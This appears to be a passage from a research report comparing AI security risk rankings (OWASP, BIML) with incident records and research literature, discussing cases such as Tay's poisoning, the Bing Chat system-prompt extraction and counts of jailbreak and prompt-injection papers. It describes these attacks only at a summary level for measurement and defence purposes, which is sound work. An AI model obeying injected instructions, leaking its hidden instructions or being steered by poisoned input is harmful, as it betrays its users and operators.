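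Evasion ranks last in the votes but appears most often in the case studies. Most of those cases were tests by researchers or companies' own red teams. For example, a group at Berkeley fooled Google's translation service, and a team at Palo Alto Networks got past a detector for networks of hijacked computers. The cases show that evasion works against commercial products, but not that criminals often use it.

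Model inversion and membership inference, ranked third and fourth in OWASP's 2023 draft, are absent from both the attacks practitioners report suffering and the ATLAS cases. Membership inference appears only once in Tidjon and Khomh's study, in an academic paper. This is weak evidence that the attacks are rare, because the attacker's queries look like an ordinary customer's and don't disrupt the system.

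In IBM's 2026 figures, companies named model inversion as their most expensive kind of AI breach, which makes the gap harder to explain. Companies may suffer inversions and not disclose them, or some may use the term for any leak of the data behind a model, including a leak from an unprotected server. An interviewer could find out by asking what the attacker did.

### Counting Tay and Bing Chat

The attack on Tay shows how one real attack would count under the different lists. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter and let it keep learning from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, the bot retrained itself on them, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself, as Kakkad and colleagues recount. Tidjon and Khomh divide the attack into four stages. The attackers reached the model and gained a way in, which required only a Twitter account, then made their changes last and caused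 harm.

On BIML's 2020 list, Tay fits both data poisoning, ranked second, and online system manipulation, ranked third, because the bot was learning while people used it. On OWASP's machine learning draft, it fits data poisoning, also ranked second, and model skewing, ranked eighth, because users fed it misleading feedback. A chatbot like Tay today would count under data and model poisoning, fifth on the 2026 LLM list, if classified by cause. Someone who classified incidents by effect might leave Tay out, because the effect was a stream of abusive posts and none of the ten LLM entries is named for that.

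Prompt injection raises the same problem. In 2023 someone used it to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its code name, "Sydney", according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). The case counts toward prompt injection, first on the 2026 list, if it is classified by cause, but toward hidden context exposure, which is eighth, if it is classified by effect. The 2023 list had no entry for leaked instructions, so the effect would have counted there as sensitive information disclosure, which was sixth.

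### Attacks that nobody records

Some organisations don't know that their AI has been attacked. In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of organisations knew of a breach and another 8% were unsure whether anyone had compromised their AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. If the unsure organisations tended to suffer attacks that are hard to notice, such as model theft, the known cases will understate those attacks.

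Other victims know they were attacked but don't report it. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, warn that companies may under-report because a detailed report could expose trade secrets. They add that the EU's AI Act won't help much with security cases, because it requires the makers of high-risk systems to report serious harm, not a compromise. If an attacker took over an AI agent but was caught before doing damage, the law wouldn't require a report. It also lets companies delete logs after six months, which may be before they notice an attack that builds up slowly.

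Better reporting is possible, as in EU aviation, where reports are compulsory, the people who make them are protected, and names are removed from the records. But even honest reports are hard to combine if everyone describes attacks differently. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that the field still lacked practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents, and proposed a common classification.

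Researchers build careers by publishing attacks, and a new attack on a famous product helps them more than the tenth example of an old one. Collections that accept demonstrations will therefore contain many kinds of attacks but too few repeats, which makes them better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how common each one is.

Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on a model. The two studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common. Planting instructions in a web page also takes much less skill than calculating an adversarial example, so the claim is more reliable for evasion than for prompt injection.

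*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), one of the two studies, collected 32 AI security incidents and traced many of them to failures to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. IBM similarly found that, among organisations with an AI breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI in 2025 and 92% did in 2026. These percentages need to be compared with the rate among organisations without an AI breach. If 90% of those also lacked such controls, the lack of controls would explain very little about why the others were breached.

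When an attacker uses a stolen password to break in and copy a model, it is unclear whether to classify the incident by its method, credential theft, or by its result, model theft. Most of the AI lists have no entry for credential theft. Leaving such cases out makes the lists look more exotic than the actual crimes, but counting them as model theft lends support to an entry whose recommended defences, such as limiting how many questions a user can ask the model, would not have stopped the thief.

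### Testing an old list on newer incidents

No published study appears to have tested the 2023 or the 2025 LLM list against incidents that came after it. Lambros and Wilson come closest. They note that existing catalogues of AI incidents and risks don't score an expert ranking against the incident record, and they set out to do so. One passage in their paper describes the comparison as a check on the 2025 list, but it uses expert ranks from the 2026 survey.

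A proper test of the 2025 edition could run as follows.

1. Fix the ten entries, with the order and definitions in OWASP's document, which is dated 18 November 2024. Later editions widened several entries, and using the wider definitions would give the old list credit for things it didn't cover.
2. Collect incidents that happened after that date. The date of the event should decide, because databases often add old cases late.
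3. Have two people label each incident without seeing the ranks, and let them record its cause and its effect separately. They also need a label for incidents that fit no entry, since a list can fail by leaving something out.
4. Choose the measure of success before looking at the results. It could be the number of incidents, the number of successful attacks or the total losses.
5. Compare the list with a simple alternative, such as ranking the entries by how many incidents each had before November 2024.

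The last step matters most. In an invented example, 200 incidents follow the list's publication, and its top three entries account for 90 of them, or 45%. Three entries out of ten would cover only 30% if all were equally common. But if the three most common types in the earlier records account for 110 of the new incidents, a simple count would have predicted them better than the experts did. The experts would still be useful if they did better on new types of attack, which have no earlier records to count. The testers could check this by scoring new and old types separately.

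A single test would give an uncertain result, because ten entries give only ten ranks to compare. Repeating the test for the 2023 edition and for the list for agents would help, as would splitting the incidents by source, since a list might predict CVEs well but criminal attacks badly.

The labels that Lambros and Wilson published cover all ten entries from 2025, so part of the work is already done. But without the original identifiers, a tester may have to match the descriptions with the public databases to find out when each flaw became known. Someone would also have to reread many of the records to separate causes from effects.

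The 2026 edition allows a cleaner test because the incidents needed to test it are only beginning to occur. Someone could publish a plan now, collect incidents that occur since 3 August 2026, and score the list against them when OWASP releases the next one.

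## How the rankings compare with research attention over time

People who rank attacks also read research papers, and some write them. If a list mostly repeats what researchers were publishing that year, a company can learn little from it about what attackers will do. One way to check for this is to compare the lists with research attention, the share of published papers devoted to each kind of attack. The available counts cover different fields and years, and all of them depend heavily on the counting method.

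### How the method of counting changes the result

The choice of search terms can strongly affect how many papers a survey finds. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) looked for new evasion attacks on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as bank records). They searched four databases for papers containing "tabular data" and either "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example". Of the 853 results, 22 qualified. They found 31 more by following citations and searching Google Scholar by hand. The database search had found only 42% of the final 53 papers, probably because many researchers who attack fraud detectors or network monitors don't describe their data as tabular.

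The choice of venues also affects how much research is counted. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) covers 72 papers on LLMs and security from selected leading conferences, but only 38 are about the security or safety of the models themselves. The rest use LLMs for jobs such as finding bugs. *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), instead took 932 papers from a public database of LLM security research.

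Somebody then has to assign each paper to a type of attack, but researchers don't use consistent names for attacks. GCG, an automated method for finding strings of text that defeat a model's safety training, appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers that Iyer and colleagues examined. A search for one of those names would miss some of those papers, and a program that treated each name as a separate attack would count GCG as 29 attacks.

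Language models now do much of the sorting. Iyer and colleagues used one to extract attacks from the papers. In a spot check, it missed 9 of 85 attacks, most of them lesser-known. Missing lesser-known attacks makes famous ones look more dominant than they are.

Finally, the comparison depends on what is counted. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent. In Iyer and colleagues' data, jailbreaking leads prompt injection by 3.7 to 1 in papers, 5.1 to 1 in distinct attacks and 6.1 to 1 in mentions. Counting citations instead of papers can reverse the order. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 24 papers on tabular data in general and 19 on cybersecurity, but the five most cited cybersecurity papers had 932 citations in total, compared with 298 for the six most cited general papers.

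### Research on classic attacks up to 2021

The broadest count of attacks on machine learning comes from a risk-scoring tool that Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) present in *FRAME*. They ran more than 250 Google Scholar queries, kept papers published since 2010 in well-known venues, and had ChatGPT extract a record of each attack. They checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8.

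Attacks on integrity, which make a model give wrong outputs, account for over 80% of the records. Attacks on availability, which slow a model down or make it useless, account for 4%, and most of the rest are attacks on privacy. The unit of counting may explain part of this imbalance. A paper that tests an attack with and without inside knowledge of the model, in two fields, produces four records, so attacks that researchers test in many variations count for more. The queries don't explain the imbalance, since about 90 of them named privacy or a privacy attack such as membership inference.

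Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%. Vision papers rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. The venue list favours vision because it includes five computer vision conferences and only one on language processing. The queries also leave out prompt injection and jailbreaks. A researcher who moved from fooling image classifiers to jailbreaking chatbots in 2022 could therefore drop out of the data, which would make the decline after 2021 look steeper than it was.

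The number of tabular data papers also peaked in 2021 and then levelled off. Dyrmishi and colleagues dated each paper by its first public version and searched in early 2025, so publication delays can't explain much of the levelling off. They suggest that interest in generative AI drew researchers away.

### Attack papers and defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited by 16 survey articles on AI security and privacy into attacks and defences. After he removed duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. He also looked at another 21 surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, which averaged 2.15 to 1.

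The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends on which surveys are included. One survey, on certified robustness (defences with mathematical guarantees), cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers. Another, on attacks that need no inside knowledge of the model, cites 5 defence papers and 172 attack papers. The totals of Zhang's figures for the 16 surveys, before he removed duplicates, give a ratio of 1.40. The ratio would be 1.92 without the survey on certified robustness and 1.10 without the one on attacks.

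Screening also changes the ratio of attacks to defences. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, started with 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defences, or 3.1 to 1. Removing duplicates and irrelevant work left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences, or 1.8 to 1.

Attacks still outnumber defences in most of these counts, and Zhang's explanation is convincing. Researchers can publish an attack after breaking one model once, under conditions they choose, whereas a defence has to survive every attack reviewers can think of without making the model slower or less accurate. In his data, security conferences published 2.1 attack papers for each defence paper, but NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, published slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

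These figures can't show whether a top ten is in the right order, because Zhang didn't count papers by type of attack across the whole field. They do give a reason not to treat the number of attack papers as a measure of danger. The gap between attacks and defences was widest in 2021, but Zhang warns that the later narrowing is probably an artefact, since surveys take time to write and cite few recent papers.

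### Papers on language models and agents since 2023

Jailbreaks dominate the research on LLMs.

| Count | Papers | On jailbreaks | On prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues, 2023 to mid-2026 | 932 | 712 | 192 |
| *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), papers from four lists on GitHub | 382 | 246 | 33 |

(A paper can count under both headings in the first row. The second row excludes surveys and papers that introduce benchmarks, and includes work on hallucination, which is a model's tendency to make things up.)

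The exact numbers are not very reliable. Iyer and colleagues checked their collection against the references of an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers it should have included. They argue that the missing papers would add no new types of attack. That may be true, but leaving out so many papers could easily make the proportions wrong. Still, the same topic is larger in both rows.

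Definitions account for some of the difference. Iyer and colleagues count an attack as prompt injection if the instructions arrive through outside material, such as a web page. This reference's definition also includes instructions that the attacker types in directly, which would cover many jailbreaks.

The share of distinct attacks that bypass a model's safety training fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026. The share that hijack a system or its tools, for instance by making an assistant send an email, rose from 5% to 16% over the same period.

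Research on agents seems to be growing fast as well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. But it required at least 20 citations for most preprints from before 2025 and none for later ones, so its figures exaggerate the growth.

### Whether the lists follow the papers

Setting the first entry on each list beside the research of the time gives a mixed picture.

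| List | First place | Research at the time |
|---|---|---|
| BIML, January 2020 | Adversarial examples | Computer vision attacks had been rising since 2017 |
| OWASP machine learning draft, 2023 | Input manipulation | Computer vision attacks had peaked two years earlier |
| OWASP LLM list, 2023 | Prompt injection | Iyer and colleagues have three papers from the first half of the year |
| OWASP LLM list, November 2024 | Prompt injection | Most LLM attacks in papers targeted safety training |
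| OWASP LLM list, August 2026 | Prompt injection | The same, with attacks on tools growing |

Research on evasion clearly came before the rankings. In 2014, six years before BIML's list, researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network. BIML's analysts suspected that the attack was getting too much coverage. It's harder to say what OWASP's volunteers were following in 2023, because they could have taken their top entry from the papers or from BIML.

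Prompt injection, by contrast, reached first place when there were few papers about it, so the later research can't have put it there. A handful of early papers might have, since Steve Wilson's first draft drew on papers and blog posts he had been collecting. After that, the list didn't follow the volume of research. Jailbreaks had several times as many papers as prompt injection in every count but never got their own entry, although voters may have thought of them as a kind of prompt injection.

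Lower down, the 2026 ranking has little in common with the amount of research on each risk. Sensitive information disclosure is second on the list, but the closest research category contains 55 of the 932 papers (6%). Unbounded consumption is sixth, and 49 papers (5%) cover attacks that exhaust a system's resources. Data and model poisoning can't be compared this way because Iyer and colleagues left attacks on training out of their main analysis.

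Excessive agency rose from eighth to third on the list while the share of tool hijacking among attacks in papers tripled. The list may have followed research, but the growing number of agents companies released in those years could also explain both changes, since it would interest voters and researchers without either group influencing the other.

To show whether research attention rises before or after an attack's ranking does, an analyst would need the number of papers on each attack per quarter (dated by first public version), the voters' scores for each edition, and the release dates of major products. Scores are needed because ranks don't show how close two entries were. The analyst could then test whether a rise in papers comes before a rise in the next vote more often than the reverse. But the LLM list has had only three editions, so each entry has changed position at most twice,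 and the definitions of several entries have also changed.

OWASP could learn more from an experiment in which it sends a digest of recent papers to a random half of its voters before the next vote. If that half ranked the attacks in the digest higher than the other half did, that would show that recent reading affects the order. OWASP would need far more than the roughly 29 voters it had in 2026 to detect a modest effect.

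### The claim that researchers study evasion while companies fear poisoning

Articles on machine learning security often contrast what researchers study with what companies worry about. Appel, for example, wrote in 2025 that most attack research focuses on evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. Her only source for this is *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021).

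The claim comes from Bieringer and colleagues' review of earlier work, not from their interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups. As evidence about practitioners, they cite two surveys. One is Kumar and colleagues' study of 28 organisations, in which poisoning and model theft got the most votes. The other is about offensive AI, a broader subject that includes criminals' use of AI as a tool. They also write that "most work focused on evasion so far" in research, but give no count or source.

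The statement about research was probably true at the time. Research on vision attacks was at its peak, and altering an image is the standard way to attack a vision model. But we can't confirm the statement from the data behind *FRAME*, because its integrity category includes several kinds of poisoning as well as evasion. Researchers did not neglect model theft either. One survey of it in Zhang's data cites 76 attack papers and 36 defence papers.

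The practitioners' answers depended on which organisations were asked. Nobody in the 28 organisations chose physical adversarial examples, such as altered road signs, as the worst threat. Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because none of those organisations made things like cars or drones. A carmaker might well have agreed with the researchers about how serious these attacks are.

The claim is out of date as of 2026. LLM researchers mostly study jailbreaks, and OWASP's voters put prompt injection first. A gap now remains for other attacks. Few papers cover leaks of sensitive information or attacks that run up huge computing bills, though both matter to the people who run LLM applications. Iyer and colleagues also examined six public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test attacks, and found that none tests for resource exhaustion, even though one published attack makes a model generate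 46 times as much text as normal.

The interviews revealed a mismatch that may last longer. The practitioners described whole workflows that included data sources, several models and the ordinary software around them, while researchers usually attacked one model in isolation. Spring and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2020. Researchers knew about the flaws in learning algorithms but had no clear way to communicate with the people who run the systems.

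### How FRAME turns papers into a ranking

*FRAME* is a tool that ranks attacks for one particular system, using research papers as evidence of how likely each attack is to succeed. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Questionnaire.** The system's owner picks a type of attacker, such as a customer, and answers questions about how much access that attacker has and how much harm each outcome would do. The tool converts the answers to numbers from 0 to 1.
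2. **Feasibility.** Each attack requires certain conditions, such as being able to alter the training data. The tool multiplies the scores for those conditions, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
3. **Success rate.** The tool looks in its records for the same attack on a similar system. If it finds none, it averages the rates from less similar cases and gives the closer ones more weight.
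4. **Likelihood.** This is feasibility × success rate. The tool calculates it separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign, and combines them as 1 − (1 − digital) × (1 − physical).
5. **Risk.** The score is 10 × likelihood × impact, with a maximum of 10.

Suppose an attack has three conditions that score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the attacker has full digital access. The product is 0.1. If the products for all the attacks range from 0.001 to 1, their base-10 logarithms range from −3 to 0. This attack's logarithm is −1, which is two-thirds of the way up that range, so its feasibility is 2/3. The attack has a 90% success rate in the papers and no physical version, so its likelihood is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

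The printed impact formula has a mistake. It multiplies (1 − severity) over all the harms an attack can do, so harms with severities of 0.5 and 0.6 would give 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and a harm with the maximum severity of 1 would make the whole score zero. Shapira and colleagues write that impact should rise with severity, so they presumably meant 1 minus that product, which is 0.8 in the first example. The attack then scores 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8.

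### The risk of circular evidence

The success rates come from papers. Researchers choose what to attack and tend to publish attacks that worked, often against models they set up themselves. If the attack in the example succeeds 90% of the time in papers but 45% against real products, its score should be 2.4 instead of 4.8.

These rates can change an attack's position in the ranking. In one of the tool's own test cases, which involved a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site, an evasion attack came first with a score of 5.98. Shapira and colleagues then assumed that the owner had retrained the model to resist such attacks. They multiplied the score by 0.3, a success rate taken from papers on that defence, and the attack fell to fourth place with 1.80.

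The tool averages success rates and ignores the number of papers, so an attack's popularity affects its score only indirectly. Popular attacks may have higher published success rates because researchers have spent years improving them. For rarely studied attacks, the tool has to estimate success rates from systems that are less like the owner's. It scores only the attacks on its list, which includes many variants of poisoning and evasion but no prompt injection. Its ranking of a chatbot's risks would therefore omit the threat that OWASP's voters put first.

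Citing agreement between such scores and the research literature as evidence for either would therefore be circular. The evaluation of *FRAME* doesn't settle whether the scores are accurate. Developers of six real systems agreed with its top five attacks, and three specialists rated its accuracy at about 9 out of 10, but all of them saw the tool's ranking before they judged it. The specialists also gave their ratings as a group, and they may have learned which attacks are dangerous from the same papers. Success rates from tests on deployed products would be better evidence, and the tool could use them without changing its formula.

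### Whether research should run ahead of incidents

Research can reasonably focus on attacks that have caused few incidents, because defences can take years to develop. Defending against some attacks on the hardware that runs a model may require new chips. If researchers waited until criminals were using an attack, companies would have no protection for a long time. In 2023, two years before EchoLeak, researchers described attacks that hide instructions in web pages and documents.

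A technique that nobody uses today may become worthwhile to attackers once companies block the easier ones, so a low incident count doesn't mean that a weakness is safe to ignore. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought. For example, Zhang says later work found that attempts to reconstruct private training data from the updates devices send to a shared model are less of a threat than early papers had suggested.

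He doubts that this justifies the current balance everywhere. Researchers have catalogued adversarial examples and membership inference for years, so another attack of the same kind probably adds less than a working defence.

A more serious objection is that researchers often choose threat models, their assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, because the mathematics is convenient. In the usual definition of evasion, an attacker may replace an input *x* with *x′* as long as

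‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε and the model's answer is wrong.

The left side is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is a small limit. This works well for images, where a small change to each pixel is invisible, and researchers can use the model's gradients (which show how each pixel affects the answer) to find the most damaging change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that most research calls a model robust if it still classifies enough of these altered test inputs correctly, and that it is unclear how this definition applies to real deployments.

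Defining an adversarial example as a small change to an input that changes the model's answer works badly for loan applications. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field, but the model would be right to change its answer. A fraudster, meanwhile, can change a dozen fields as long as the application looks plausible. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) makes the same criticism about images, since real attackers don't need to keep their changes invisible. Real attackers also rarely have full knowledge of the model, although 52% of the attacks recorded in the *FRAME* data assume it.

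Many of the cases in MITRE ATLAS were researchers' tests, and *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that it's sometimes unclear who else would want to carry out such an attack.

Network security is the clearest example of the gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past an intrusion detector. An outsider can't see the detector's gradients and usually can't send it test queries. But the same paper describes simple, blind changes to network traffic as practical, because they require no knowledge of the model. Evasion can therefore deserve a high ranking even if attackers never use most of the published methods for it.
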